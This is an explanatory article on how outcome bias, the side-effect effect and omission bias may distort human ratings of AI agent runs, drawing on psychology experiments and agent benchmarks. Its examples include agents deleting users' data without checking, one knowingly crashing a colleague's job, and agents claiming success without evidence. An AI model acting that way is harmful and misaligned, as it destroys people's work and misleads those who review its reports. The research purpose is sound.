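# How Moral Attribution Biases Affect Human Ratings of AI Agents

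## What raters judge and how their judgments can be skewed

When people judge an action, they also judge whether the agent did wrong, whether it intended what happened, and how much blame it deserves. Psychologists call these judgments moral attributions and have described three patterns in them. People tend to judge an action more harshly when it happens to end badly (the outcome effect). They tend to call a foreseen bad side effect intentional and a foreseen good one unintentional (the side-effect effect, or Knobe effect, after the philosopher Joshua Knobe). They also tend to judge causing harm by acting as worse than allowing equal harm by doing nothing (omission bias).

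Psychologists identified these patterns mainly by using short stories about people. The patterns matter for AI because developers ask people to rate what AI agents do, then use the ratings to compare agents and train new ones. If luck affects the ratings, it may also affect leaderboard rankings and what models learn. Much of the evidence on how far this happens is indirect.

### Agents, runs and ratings

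An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions and not only by answering in text. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes agents that operate a computer. Such an agent takes an instruction in ordinary language, reads the screen, moves the pointer, types and delivers a result. The record of each attempt, called an agent run, contains the steps, their results and the agent's final message. Runs can be long. Those collected for *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) average 55 steps, and annotators worked for between 5 and 20 hours on each task.

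A rater is anyone who scores or compares runs, paid or not. Some raters give scores, as in *LH-Bench* (2026), where experts scored interfaces that agents had built from design files, and a score of 4 or more counted as a pass. Others choose between two attempts at the same task. A judge on CoArena watches replays of both runs, sees both final results, and picks one without knowing which agent is which. The judge may also declare a tie, reject both or abstain. The raters in *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) were users who asked two hidden models for a website and voted for the one they preferred, which yielded 6,858 comparisons. Those users voted on finished websites, so the result made up much of the evidence they had.

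In a third format, raters apply labels. For *CUARewardBench* (2025), by Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, annotators marked whether a run succeeded and whether selected steps were good or bad. They looked for bad steps in successful runs and good steps in failed ones, since a run can succeed despite a blunder. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) had annotators answer separate questions about success, side effects and pointless repetition. *BrowserArena* (2025) combined labels with a comparison by having users recruited through Prolific mark the faulty steps in two runs and then vote for left, right or a tie.

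Developers use these ratings for evaluation and fine-tuning. For evaluation, Kovuru and Jannu turn votes into a leaderboard with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each agent a strength score and uses the gap between two scores to predict how often one agent beats the other. Fine-tuning is the training that follows a language model's initial training on text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual method. Developers start with a model that can follow instructions, collect records of which outputs people preferred (preference data), and train a reward model to predict those preferences. They then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Lambert calls the reward at best a proxy for what developers want. Developers also have other training signals. For tasks with checkable answers, for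 example, a program can supply the reward instead.

Researchers also use human labels to test automatic judges, which they build because human raters are slow and expensive. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built one such judge in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, and they warn that errors at this stage corrupt both benchmarks and training data.

### One deletion, told several ways

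Suppose a user asks an agent to free space on a shared disk. The agent reads in the system's documentation that nine in ten folders have a backup. It then finds a large folder that nobody has opened for months and deletes it without checking, although a single command would have shown whether that folder had a backup.

Suppose an agent takes the same steps on the same information in two runs, but a backup exists only in the first. The user loses nothing in the first run and months of work in the second. If raters mark the second run lower, that difference is an outcome effect. Philosophers call such cases moral luck, because blame seems to depend on something outside the agent's control.

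An example of the side-effect effect keeps the backup in place and adds a colleague. Before deleting, the agent records in its notes that the deletion will also affect the colleague's overnight job. In the harmful version, the job needs a file in the folder and will crash. In the helpful version, the job was about to run out of disk space and will now finish. In both versions, the notes add that the job has no bearing on the task, and the agent goes ahead with the deletion. Raters show the side-effect effect if they say that the agent intentionally crashed the job in the harmful version but did not intentionally rescue it in the helpful one.

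The version without a backup can illustrate omission bias if an automatic clean-up rule, rather than the agent, deletes the folder at midnight. The agent reads the rule beforehand and could warn the user with one message, but doesn't. The same files are lost, and the chance beforehand that a backup existed is the same. Raters who score this run higher than the one in which the agent deleted the folder itself are treating the omission as the lesser fault.

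The story is invented, but similar incidents have been reported. In August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot had Claude, Anthropic's AI, write a script to clean up the files that agents leave behind. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, a safety test of the script ended with the loss of 700 GB of data and a week's work. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports the loss of months of work. Incidents like these make the news because something was lost, while an agent that deletes a folder without checking it and does no harm is rarely reported.

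### Five questions a rater may be answering

"Rate this run" can mean several things, and the missing backup bears on some of them and not on others.

| Question | What the answer properly turns on | Should the backup's existence matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Was the decision good? | What the agent knew or could have known, the odds, the stakes, the cost of checking | No, once the rater knows the odds |
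| Was it wrong? | Whether the agent knowingly broke a norm, and for what reason | No, on most views |
| Is the agent to blame? | What it caused, what it foresaw, what it could have prevented | Disputed |
| Was the effect intended? | What the agent aimed at, and perhaps what it foresaw | No |
| Was the result good? | The state of the disk and the files afterwards | Yes |

The first row concerns ex ante quality, meaning how good the decision was given what the agent knew, or could have known, when it acted. The agent could have known about the missing backup, since one command would have revealed it. But it failed to run that command in both versions, so the failure should lower its rating equally in both.

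Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, lists studies that all claim to measure moral judgment but ask different questions, such as whether a behavior is bad, wrong, permissible or blameworthy. Malle sorts these wordings into four classes. Evaluations of good and bad can apply to anything, including accidents. Norm judgments are about what an agent may or must do, and people mostly make them before the action. Wrongness judgments identify intentional violations, and the fourth class is blame. Malle leaves out "responsible" because the word is too ambiguous. A rater who calls the agent responsible for the lost files may mean only that it caused the loss. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, treat punishment, praise and character as further questions, and suggest that people weigh intentions and outcomes differently because the judgments serve different purposes. Punishment,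 for example, is meant to deter, while a judgment of wrongness identifies an intention. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, directly compared the roles of consequence, causation, belief and desire in moral judgment.

Whether an agent intended an effect matters especially in AI safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines misalignment as harm that a system knowingly causes against its developer's intent, and a mistake as harm that it causes unknowingly. The two call for different remedies. The crashed job in the example looks more like misalignment, since the agent predicted it in its notes. But an agent can know about an effect without aiming at it, and a rater who has only a box marked "intentional" cannot record the difference.

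Some labeling schemes keep a few of these questions apart. Rosset and colleagues give each run a process score for how well the agent carried out each part of the task, and a separate yes-or-no outcome label for whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but is then blocked by a login page can earn full process credit and still fail on outcome. An unrequested side effect, such as buying a warranty nobody wanted, almost always fails the run on outcome but removes only part of the process score. In *RealGUINoise* (2026), annotators worked from a list of unsafe actions and unsafe consequences for each task. Deleting files without checking would count as an unsafe action, and the loss of the files as an unsafe consequence.

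Small differences in a criterion's wording change how much a rating depends on luck. The side-effects question in *AgentRewardBench* covers unnecessary actions that "could lead to" unintended effects, while the criterion in *CUARewardBench* covers unintended changes that the agent did cause and that someone would have to put right. A reckless deletion that turned out harmless may therefore be flagged under the first but not the second. *LPS-Bench* (2026) counts a run as safe only if every planning and tool-use step meets a safety criterion written for the case. If that criterion required a backup check, the reckless deletion would fail whether or not it caused harm. *OSReward* (2026) uses an automatic filter to discard runs spoiled by network failures or frozen programs, so that a "fail" reflects the agent and not its surroundings. This removes one kind of bad luck, but the filter would still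 keep a run in which a deletion caused harm because there happened to be no backup.

A pairwise vote usually doesn't show whether the rater was judging the agent's decision or its result. The raters in *LH-Bench* who compared two interfaces clicked "I prefer this", which is reasonable for a finished interface, where the result is most of what matters. If raters used the same button to compare the two deletions, a developer couldn't tell whether they were rating the agent's judgment or the state of the disk.

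### When a difference in ratings is a bias

A gap between the ratings of two runs is not yet a bias. It becomes one relative to a standard, which says how large the gap ought to be for the question at hand. Write $R$ for the average rating that people give and $S$ for the rating the standard calls for. Then

$$\text{bias} = (R_{\text{backup}} - R_{\text{no backup}}) - (S_{\text{backup}} - S_{\text{no backup}}).$$

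If the question is whether the result was good, the second bracket is large, and raters who scored both runs alike would be wrong. If the question is ex ante quality and the raters know the risk the agent faced, the second bracket is zero and the whole observed gap is bias.

Much ordinary rating falls between these cases, and the rater does not know everything the agent knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, sort the relevant information by who has it: the decision maker alone, the judge alone, or both. Only the judge has information about the outcome. The outcome has no direct bearing on the quality of the decision, but it can be evidence about what the decision maker knew or did. In a made-up example, half of all agents are careful and lose data in 1% of their clean-ups, while the other half are careless and lose it in 20%. A rater who sees only that files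 are missing should put the chance that the agent is careless at about 95%, compared with about 45% if nothing is missing. It is therefore reasonable to give the agent with missing files a lower rating. But once the rater can see from the log that the agent skipped the check, the loss is no further evidence that it did.

Baron and Hershey also consider it proper to use an outcome to estimate the odds for similar future decisions, just as people can learn something about an unfamiliar deck by drawing cards from it. Since the nine-in-ten figure is already established, people learn almost nothing about the odds from one lost folder.

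Agent runs seem suited to the stricter standard because the log preserves much of what the agent had read at each step, a more complete record than human decision makers usually leave. But Baron and Hershey note that judges have more reason to rely on outcomes when decision makers want to mislead them about what they knew, and Rosset and colleagues list claims of success without evidence among the errors that agents make. A rater who cannot trust the agent's final message and has no time to review fifty screenshots may be right to check the outcome on the disk.

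Knowing the outcome can distort a rating in two ways. The first is through hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more likely, or easier to foresee, once one knows that it happened. A rater who learns of the loss decides that the backup was always likely to be missing. In the second, the rater accepts that the risk was one in ten but still marks the decision down because of the loss. The gap between the two ratings is not enough to tell which one is wrong. Skipping a one-line check at a one-in-ten risk of losing months of work was arguably a poor decision in both versions, so the rating for the lucky run may be the one that is too high. That possibility matters most in training, where a high rating encourages the agent to do the same again.

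The correct standard is harder to establish for the other two patterns. The term "omission bias" implies that equal harm deserves equal judgment, and many people reject that premise. Cushman and Young (2011) observe that ordinary judgments of this kind, such as the view that killing is worse than letting die, often agree with philosophical principles and legal distinctions. A developer may still want an agent to treat a failure to warn as seriously as a deletion, but that is a choice of standard, and raters who were never told of it are not mistaken if they judge differently. In the example of the colleague's job, the agent's aim and foresight are the same in both versions, so the answers should match if "intentional" describes only the agent's state of mind. Whether ordinary speakers use the word that way is disputed. The standard for blame is also hard to establish. Baron and Hershey grant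 that punishing worse consequences more heavily can make sense as a general rule, partly because it is often hard to find out what someone knew.

### How experiments isolate the effects

To measure any of these gaps, researchers need cases that differ in only one respect, and real runs almost never do. Two runs in an arena come from different agents and differ in dozens of ways, including luck. Most of the evidence therefore comes from vignettes, short written stories that participants judge. The researcher can change one sentence ("there was a backup") and keep the rest fixed. But vignettes are less realistic. Kupfer and colleagues point out that most experiments use simplified material that is easy to interpret, while real wrongdoing is often ambiguous. A rater of a real run, for example, has to work out from the log what the agent knew, which a vignette can state directly.

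In a between-subjects design, each participant sees one version of the case, and the researcher compares groups. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees all versions. Baron and Hershey used both. In their first experiment, every participant judged the same medical decisions with a good and a bad outcome, and the researchers placed matching cases as far apart in the list as they could. In their fifth, nobody saw two cases that differed only in outcome. Within-subjects designs make small effects easier to distinguish from noise because each participant is compared with themselves. But they may also shrink the effect, because participants remember and repeat their earlier answer, or notice what the researcher has changed and correct for it. A rater who scores one run at a time is closer to a between-subjects participant, because they can't compare the run with one that differed only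 by luck.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often report an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by their standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{SD}.$$

If raters give the deletion an average of 60 out of 100 when a backup existed and 50 when it did not, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20, then d is 0.5. By convention, about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Because d measures only the size of the gap, whether the gap is a bias depends on what raters were asked. A d of 0.8 would be unremarkable if the question was "was the result good?" but troubling if it was "was the decision good?"

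## Experiments on how outcomes change blame

Baron and Hershey tested whether people give outcomes too much weight by using cases in which the outcome deserved none. To create these cases, they told participants everything relevant that the decision maker knew, including the odds. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates read a list of medical decisions. One concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. The man survives in one version and dies in the other. Participants rated the decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), and the instructions reminded them to judge the thinking that went into it.

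Participants rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when it failed. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, the average gap was 0.70 points. Participants rated the success higher in 44% of comparisons, the failure higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. Many said they had repeated earlier answers, so the within-subjects design probably made the measured effect smaller.

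Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had not taken it into account, yet all four had rated the successes higher on average. This sample is very small, but the answers suggest that people can misjudge whether an outcome has swayed them.

### Ruling out other explanations

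Participants may have suspected that real physicians know more than a short story can convey, so the third experiment used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could know more than the stated odds. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated people who chose a gamble about 10 points higher if it won than if it lost. They rated people who turned down a gamble about 5 points lower if it would have won than if it would have lost.

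Participants might also have taken a death as a sign that the surgeon lacked skill. In the fourth experiment, the physician who made the decision did not perform the operation, and Baron and Hershey excluded decision ratings from participants who thought the outcome was relevant to those ratings. A gap of about 3 points remained between ratings for good and bad outcomes.

In the fifth experiment, participants imagined another student choosing between two decks of cards, where a red card would win both of them $20. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other was a mystery deck of unknown proportions. In one condition, the student drew first from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Drawing a red card suggests that the mystery deck has more red cards than black, so switching is a mistake after a red card and right after a black one. The student who lost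 both times had made a better decision than the student who won both times. But of the 29 participants who read about two wins, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read about two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

Baron and Hershey suspected that an outcome draws attention to the arguments on one side of a decision. For example, a death in surgery would draw attention to the risk of dying. Participants rated how much each argument mattered, and their ratings fit this idea for some decisions but not others, so attention explains at most part of the effect.

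Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online. Each person read only one version and had to state correctly what share of patients die from the operation before rating anything. The physician's decision received an average rating of 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a d of 1.10. When the patient made the decision himself, d was 0.77. Aiyer and colleagues put the original effects for these two comparisons at 0.53 and 0.21, though they warn against comparing effect sizes across designs. They tested only one story. Because every group learned the outcome before rating the decision, the study can't show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

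Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, these participants generally thought they should take the outcome into account, averaging above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 44 people answered "probably not" or "definitely not", and even they rated successes higher (d = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08). Everyone answered this question after rating the decision, so some may have been defending the rating they had just given. Still, many ordinary raters apparently would not accept that letting the outcome affect their rating was a mistake.

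### From a flood to blame

Stories about accidents rarely include the odds, so a bad ending can also change how risky the action seems. *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) studies this effect with a story about a strawberry farmer, Ms. Russel, who houses her fruit pickers near a river that flooded two years ago. She took precautions in previous years and no flood came. This year she believes there will be no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens instead. In the neutral ending, the river stays low. In the bad ending, an unexpected downpour floods the houses, killing a worker and his two children.

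The final sample had 169 people, who each read one ending and answered six questions in a fixed order. The first two asked how likely a flood had been, objectively, and whether Ms. Russel had good reasons to believe that there would be none. Kneer and Skoczeń use the second as a measure of subjective probability, the risk as it looked from her position. The next two asked whether she was aware of a substantial risk (recklessness) and whether she should have been (negligence). The last two asked how blameworthy she was and how much punishment she deserved. The ending affected the answers to all six, with effect sizes of d = 0.70 for blame and d = 1.18 for punishment.

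Kneer and Skoczeń then used mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides an effect according to the intermediate judgments it seems to pass through. With subjective probability as the first intermediate and negligence as the second, the total effect $c$ of the ending on blame divides into

$$c = c' + a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + a_1k\,b_2.$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the ending's own effects on the two intermediates, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the links from each intermediate to blame, and $k$ is the link from probability to negligence. The direct effect, $c'$, is the rest of the ending's effect on blame.

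The ending had no significant direct effect on judgments of negligence ($a_2$). It influenced them through judgments of probability, along the path $a_1k\,b_2$. People who read about the flood thought that Ms. Russel had weaker grounds for expecting a dry year, which made them more willing to say that she should have seen the danger, and so they blamed her more. Part of the ending's effect on blame also passed through probability alone. After the analysis accounted for these judgments, the ending's direct effect on blame was no longer significant (p = 0.160).

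This evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the outcome effect. Kneer and Skoczeń randomly assigned the endings but could not randomly assign beliefs about probability, so blame might shape those beliefs instead of resulting from them. *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin, 2023) describes a rival theory, the culpable control model, in which people first blame the agent because of the outcome and then justify the blame by finding negligence. Mediation analysis can't easily separate the two accounts when people give all their answers in one sitting.

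Punishment followed a different pattern. Only about a third of the ending's effect on punishment passed through probability and negligence, and the probability that mattered was the objective one, not the risk Ms. Russel perceived. The other two thirds was direct, at least as far as these measures can show. One explanation is that people think a penalty should depend on the harm done as well as the agent's carelessness. Baron and Hershey add that such a rule may set clearer precedents, even when a judge knows exactly what someone knew.

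In their second experiment, Kneer and Skoczeń showed both endings side by side to another 84 people. A second farmer, Ms. Miller, was in the same situation as Ms. Russel but had a different outcome, and every question named both women. The effect on blame fell to d = 0.49 and the effect on punishment to 0.63. More than 60% of participants gave the two farmers identical blame ratings, and 49% gave them identical punishment. The difference in objective probability was no longer significant, and the difference in subjective probability was barely significant. The slider for entering probabilities was hard to set precisely. If ratings within 5 points of each other count as equal, about four in five participants gave both farmers the same probabilities.

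### Wrongness, blame and punishment

Researchers agree that punishment depends heavily on outcomes, but they disagree about blame. Cushman found that judgments of wrongness and permissibility depend mainly on the agent's mental states, while blame and punishment also depend on whether the agent caused harm. According to Kupfer and colleagues' summary of the wrongness results, people called an action wrong mainly to the extent that the agent wanted harm and believed it would follow, whether or not it did. Cushman explains the difference with two processes, one that evaluates what the agent believed and wanted, and another that starts from the harm and traces it to whoever caused it. The second process has little influence on judgments of wrongness but strongly affects blame and punishment. On this account, people may judge that someone who hurts another person by accident did nothing wrong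 but still deserves some blame.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, the Control Principle holds that we can assess people morally only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. Philosophers see a puzzle because they assume that people who accept this principle also blame a drunk driver who kills a child more than one who happens to get home safely. In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery (2019) tested whether people do blame the first driver more when they can compare the two cases.

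In their story, a mother running a bath tells her two-year-old to stand beside the tub, then leaves the room for five minutes to answer the phone. She returns to find him either drowned or still standing there. Kneer and Machery had 196 participants in the between-subjects version and 95 in the within-subjects version. The table shows the results alongside those for the flood.

| Story and judgment | d when each person saw one case | d when each person saw both | Share rating both agents the same |
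|---|---|---|---|
| Bath, wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Bath, blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Bath, punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |
| Flood, blame | 0.70 | 0.49 | Over 60% |
| Flood, punishment | 1.18 | 0.63 | 49% |

In the bath story, the outcome affected ratings of blame and wrongness about equally, and affected punishment much more. A second story, about a toymaker who uses a new paint without testing it for lead, showed the same pattern. When each person read only one version, the effect size (d) was 0.36 for wrongness, 0.33 for blame and 1.07 for punishment. These results support Cushman's claim that two processes are at work, but they group blame with wrongness instead of punishment. Wording may partly explain the difference. Kneer and Skoczeń point out that Cushman asked about "blame", while the studies with conflicting results asked how "blameworthy" the agent was.

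Kneer and Machery also asked 566 people what the mother knew. Participants who read that the boy drowned were no more likely to say that she knew or believed an accident would happen. But they put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% among those who read that he was safe, and they agreed more strongly that she should have expected it. This fits the route that Kneer and Skoczeń later found in the flood story. In the bath study, however, participants judged wrongness or punishment before probability and negligence, so the pattern doesn't depend on asking about risk first.

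Nobes and colleagues think that many reported outcome effects are effects of perceived negligence. They argue that most vignettes leave out how careful the agent was, so readers fill the gap. People tend to assume that someone who caused an accident was careless, and more careless when the result is worse. In one of Cushman's stories, Jenny is welding in a sculpture class and either burns her partner's hand or doesn't. The story doesn't mention precautions, so a reader who learns of the burn may reasonably suppose that Jenny should have checked with the teacher, and may blame her for not checking rather than for the burn itself.

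Nobes and colleagues varied negligence as well as outcome. In their first experiment, 300 people read about Peter Garmess, who comes home, hears noises upstairs and kills a man he finds in his daughter's bedroom. Depending on the version, he uses a baseball bat or a gun, and the man is a burglar or the daughter's boyfriend, whom Garmess has never met. The victim's identity accounted for about 15% of the variation in punishment ratings and 4% of the variation in blame, after setting aside variation due to the other factors. It also accounted for 19% of the variation in how negligent Garmess seemed, against 4% for the weapon. Garmess chose the weapon but could not have known who the man was, so participants' judgments of his negligence depended more on something he couldn't control than on his own choice.

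In the second experiment, Garmess was either armed or unarmed and the suspected intruder was either harmed or unharmed. With this sharper contrast, the outcome had a strong direct effect on punishment. For blame and wrongness, Nobes and colleagues conclude that outcomes matter mainly because they change perceived negligence. People usually reserve severe punishment for cases that combine negligence with harm. Nobes and colleagues cite an earlier study by Nobes and Martin, in which a driver steered through a pile of leaves. When the pile hid only sticks, 3.1% of participants wanted the driver jailed. When it hid two children, 79.8% wanted a sentence of several months or more.

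Deaths of children probably produce larger effects than most other outcomes do. Nobes and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Robbennolt, which found average correlations of 0.08 between the severity of an outcome and responsibility, and 0.17 between severity and blame. A separate meta-analysis by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) found an average correlation of 0.17 for hindsight bias, which corresponds to a d of about 0.35 with two groups of equal size. They estimated that the bias might change the decisions of between none and about a quarter of people, depending on the task.

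### Whether the effect is an error

If outcomes change blame by changing perceived risk, then whether the change in blame is a mistake depends on whether the change in perceived risk is. *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (Hedden, 2019) argues that the change in perceived risk often isn't a mistake. Hedden gives two reasons why people who learn that an accident happened should raise their estimate of how strongly the evidence available beforehand pointed to it.

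Learning the outcome can give a judge reason to revise their view of what the earlier evidence supported. First, the judge rarely has all the evidence. A railroad employee, for example, has seen things that no briefing can convey to jurors. Since evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, a derailment is some reason to think that the employee's evidence pointed to one. Second, even a judge who has all the evidence may be unsure what it supports. In Hedden's example, somebody analyzing medical data can't remember which of two formulas is right. One gives an exposed person a 0.999 chance of cancer, the other gives 0.001, and they seem equally likely to be correct. If an exposed person then develops the cancer, Bayes' rule raises confidence in the first formula from 50% to 99.9%, so the diagnosis helps the analyst interpret the original data.

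A short calculation shows how large a reasonable shift could be. Suppose a rater's uncertainty about the chance of an accident has mean $m$ and variance $v$. A rater who learns that the accident happened should raise the estimate to $m + v/m$, and one who learns that it didn't should lower it to $m - v/(1-m)$. The gap between them is

$$\frac{v}{m(1-m)}.$$

If a rater thinks the chance of a toddler climbing into a bath is equally likely to be 30% or 70%, then $m = 0.5$ and $v = 0.04$, so the reasonable gap is 16 percentage points. Kneer and Machery observed a gap of about 11. The story gives little information about how obedient the boy usually is, so a gap of that size can't by itself show that their participants reasoned badly.

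The same formula shows why Baron and Hershey's results are harder to defend. If the rater knows that 8% of patients die, $v$ is zero, and so is the reasonable gap. Baron and Hershey supplied the odds because they anticipated much of Hedden's first argument. They admit that participants may have disbelieved the figure, but nothing in the story gave participants a reason to. Hedden defends only some instances of hindsight bias. He allows that people may change their views more than the evidence warrants, or for the wrong reasons, such as a wish for closure.

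Nobes and colleagues extend the defense from probability to negligence, because an accident can be evidence of carelessness. On this view, people who blame the unlucky agent more are responding to apparent carelessness rather than to luck. *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck* similarly argues that a driver who hits a child was not simply unlucky if the way they drove made hitting one fairly likely. Kneer and Machery object that negligence, in criminal law and in most ethical theories, depends on the probability at the time of the action. Their objection rules out judging someone by a probability that already includes the result, but it still allows the result to be used as evidence of how large the risk was at the time, which is all that Hedden needs.

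Kneer and Skoczeń argue that if people considered outcomes relevant to probability or blame, they should rate two agents differently even when they see both and know that only luck separates them. If the difference appears between groups but disappears in direct comparison, there are at least preliminary grounds for calling it a bias. By this test, they judge the outcome effects on probability, recklessness and negligence in the flood story to be errors, and tentatively the effect on blame as well. The effect on punishment remains in direct comparison, so they don't regard it as an error in itself, although they suspect that bias explains part of its size in the between-subjects experiment. People's stated principles are consistent with these judgments. When Kneer and Machery described two people who do the same thing and whose outcomes differ only by chance, 83% of participants agreed that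 the two were equally blameworthy, and 64% that they deserved equal punishment.

The test is evidence against the idea that an outcome is part of what "probability" or "blameworthy" means, but it is weaker evidence against Hedden. A person who sees both farmers knows that their situations were identical, so whatever the flood reveals about the risk Ms. Russel took, it also reveals about Ms. Miller's. A perfectly rational rater would therefore give the two women the same probability when comparing them, but after reading about only one, the rater's answer would still depend on which one it was. Both accounts predict that the effect disappears in direct comparison.

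The comparison also has practical weaknesses. Participants who notice what the researchers changed may answer consistently only because consistency looks fair. Kneer and Skoczeń accept that some biases may survive a direct comparison, so a persistent difference, such as the one in punishment, would not prove that people endorse it on reflection. Although most participants blamed the two farmers equally, a sizable minority did not, so the average difference in blame was still close to medium in size.

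Telling participants the odds separates the explanations better because it removes the uncertainty that Hedden's argument depends on. In a later experiment, Kneer and Skoczeń had an expert state the probability of harm, and this reduced the outcome effect more than their other remedies did. Hedden is wary of hiding outcomes from jurors because it may make their judgments less accurate. Hiding outcomes could also mislead raters who have not read an agent's log.

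## Experiments on good and bad side effects

In experiments on side effects, the agent knows what will happen and goes ahead anyway, unlike Ms. Russel, the strawberry farmer, who did not know that the river would flood. *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe, 2003) used a story about the chairman of a company. The vice-president tells him that a new program will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, which harms the environment as predicted. In the other version, the program helps the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about that either.

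Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one version each. Of those who read about the harm, 82% said that the chairman had intentionally harmed the environment, while 23% of those who read about the help said that he had intentionally helped it. His goal, knowledge and stated indifference were the same in both versions. Knobe and Bertram Malle had earlier concluded that people call an effect intentional only when the agent was trying to bring it about, which implies that both groups should have answered no.

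The answers might have reflected views about corporations, so Knobe wrote a second story, in which a lieutenant orders a squad to the top of a hill and cares only about taking the hill. In one version, the move puts the soldiers in the enemy's line of fire, and some die. In the other, it takes them out of the line of fire. Among 42 people, 77% of those who read the first version said the lieutenant had intentionally put the soldiers in danger, while 30% of those who read the second said he had intentionally taken them out of it. Participants in both experiments also rated how much blame or praise the agent deserved, from 0 to 6, and blame averaged 4.8 and praise 1.4.

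### Larger samples and more stories

*Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) repeated the chairman experiment with a random sample of people living in private households in Germany. Earlier studies had used whoever was easy to recruit, often students. Of the 1,152 people who read a slightly shortened story about harm, 90.5% said that the chairman had acted intentionally. Of the 1,143 who read the one about help, 92.5% said that he had not. The share who said he had acted intentionally differed by 83 percentage points between the two groups, a wider gap than in nearly all earlier studies of the same story.

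The size of the effect varied between groups. The gap was about 20 points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among natives, and about 11 points larger among managers than among other people. It was about 7 points smaller among members of religious communities. Women showed a slightly larger gap than men, but the evidence for this is weak. None of the five personality traits in the survey predicted the answers about intention, although Adam Feltz and Edward Cokely had linked a stronger effect to extraversion in several earlier experiments.

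Schmidt-Petri and colleagues treat these group differences as leads for later studies, because they tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. The version of the story people read explained their answers far better than any of their characteristics did. A company hiring raters from the German public could therefore expect the effect in almost any panel, at least for stories like this one.

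Because a single story may have quirks of its own, psychologists published two experiments in 2021 in which each participant judged 24 different stories, never two versions of the same one. Some stories had harmful side effects and others had helpful ones. The agents in the stories said they were "not able to be concerned" with the side effect, since "I don't care" can sound like a hostile choice. In the first experiment, 78 students rated harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones, and gave more blame for harm than praise for help. Both patterns held whether the story described the agent as a good or a bad person.

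The effect also persists when the same people judge both chairmen. When Feltz and Cokely gave participants both versions, average agreement that the chairman acted intentionally was 5.0 out of 7 for the harm and 2.1 for the help. By the test that Kneer and Skoczeń applied to the two farmers, this is some evidence that people do not regard the difference as an error. But people differ a good deal in how they answer. When Shaun Nichols and Joseph Ulatowski showed people both versions, roughly a third said the chairman acted intentionally in both, a third said he did so in neither, and only the remaining third said he harmed intentionally but did not help intentionally.

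### Intention, and blame against praise

McGuire (2014) points out in *Three Ambiguities in the Knobe Effect* that Knobe reported a second asymmetry besides the one in judgments of intention. People are more willing to blame an agent for a bad side effect than to praise one for a good side effect. The two asymmetries usually occur together, but each can vary without the other.

In the German data, blame for the harm averaged 5.18 on a scale from 1 to 6, and praise for the help averaged 2.44, a gap of 2.74 points. Among people who called the effect intentional, the averages were 5.34 for blame and 3.90 for praise. Among people who said it wasn't, they were 3.70 and 2.32. About half of the gap therefore remains between people who gave the same answer about intention. The comparison is rough, because only 86 people thought the help was intentional, and a point of praise may not mean as much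 as a point of blame.

McGuire describes a later experiment by Knobe, in which the head of a company in Nazi Germany makes changes to increase profits. As a side effect, the changes will either violate or fulfill a law meant to identify people for deportation to concentration camps. He doesn't care which. Of the people who read that he violated the law, the morally better side effect, 81% said that he did so intentionally, compared with 31% of those who read that he fulfilled it. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they blamed him.

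Most forms for rating AI agents could pick up only the asymmetry between blame and praise. An overall score has no separate place for intention, but raters can take points off for a harmful side effect and add points for a helpful one. In the example of the deleted folder, suppose that raters give 60 out of 100 to a run that doesn't affect the colleague's job, 40 to one that crashes it, and 63 to one that rescues it. The asymmetry is then

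$$(R_{\text{neutral}} - R_{\text{harm}}) - (R_{\text{help}} - R_{\text{neutral}}) = 20 - 3 = 17.$$

Some forms give raters no way to credit an agent for good side effects. For example, the side-effects questions in *AgentRewardBench* and *CUARewardBench* cover only unwanted effects. The asymmetry in judgments of intention would appear only on a form with a question about intention, perhaps included to help a developer tell misalignment from mistakes.

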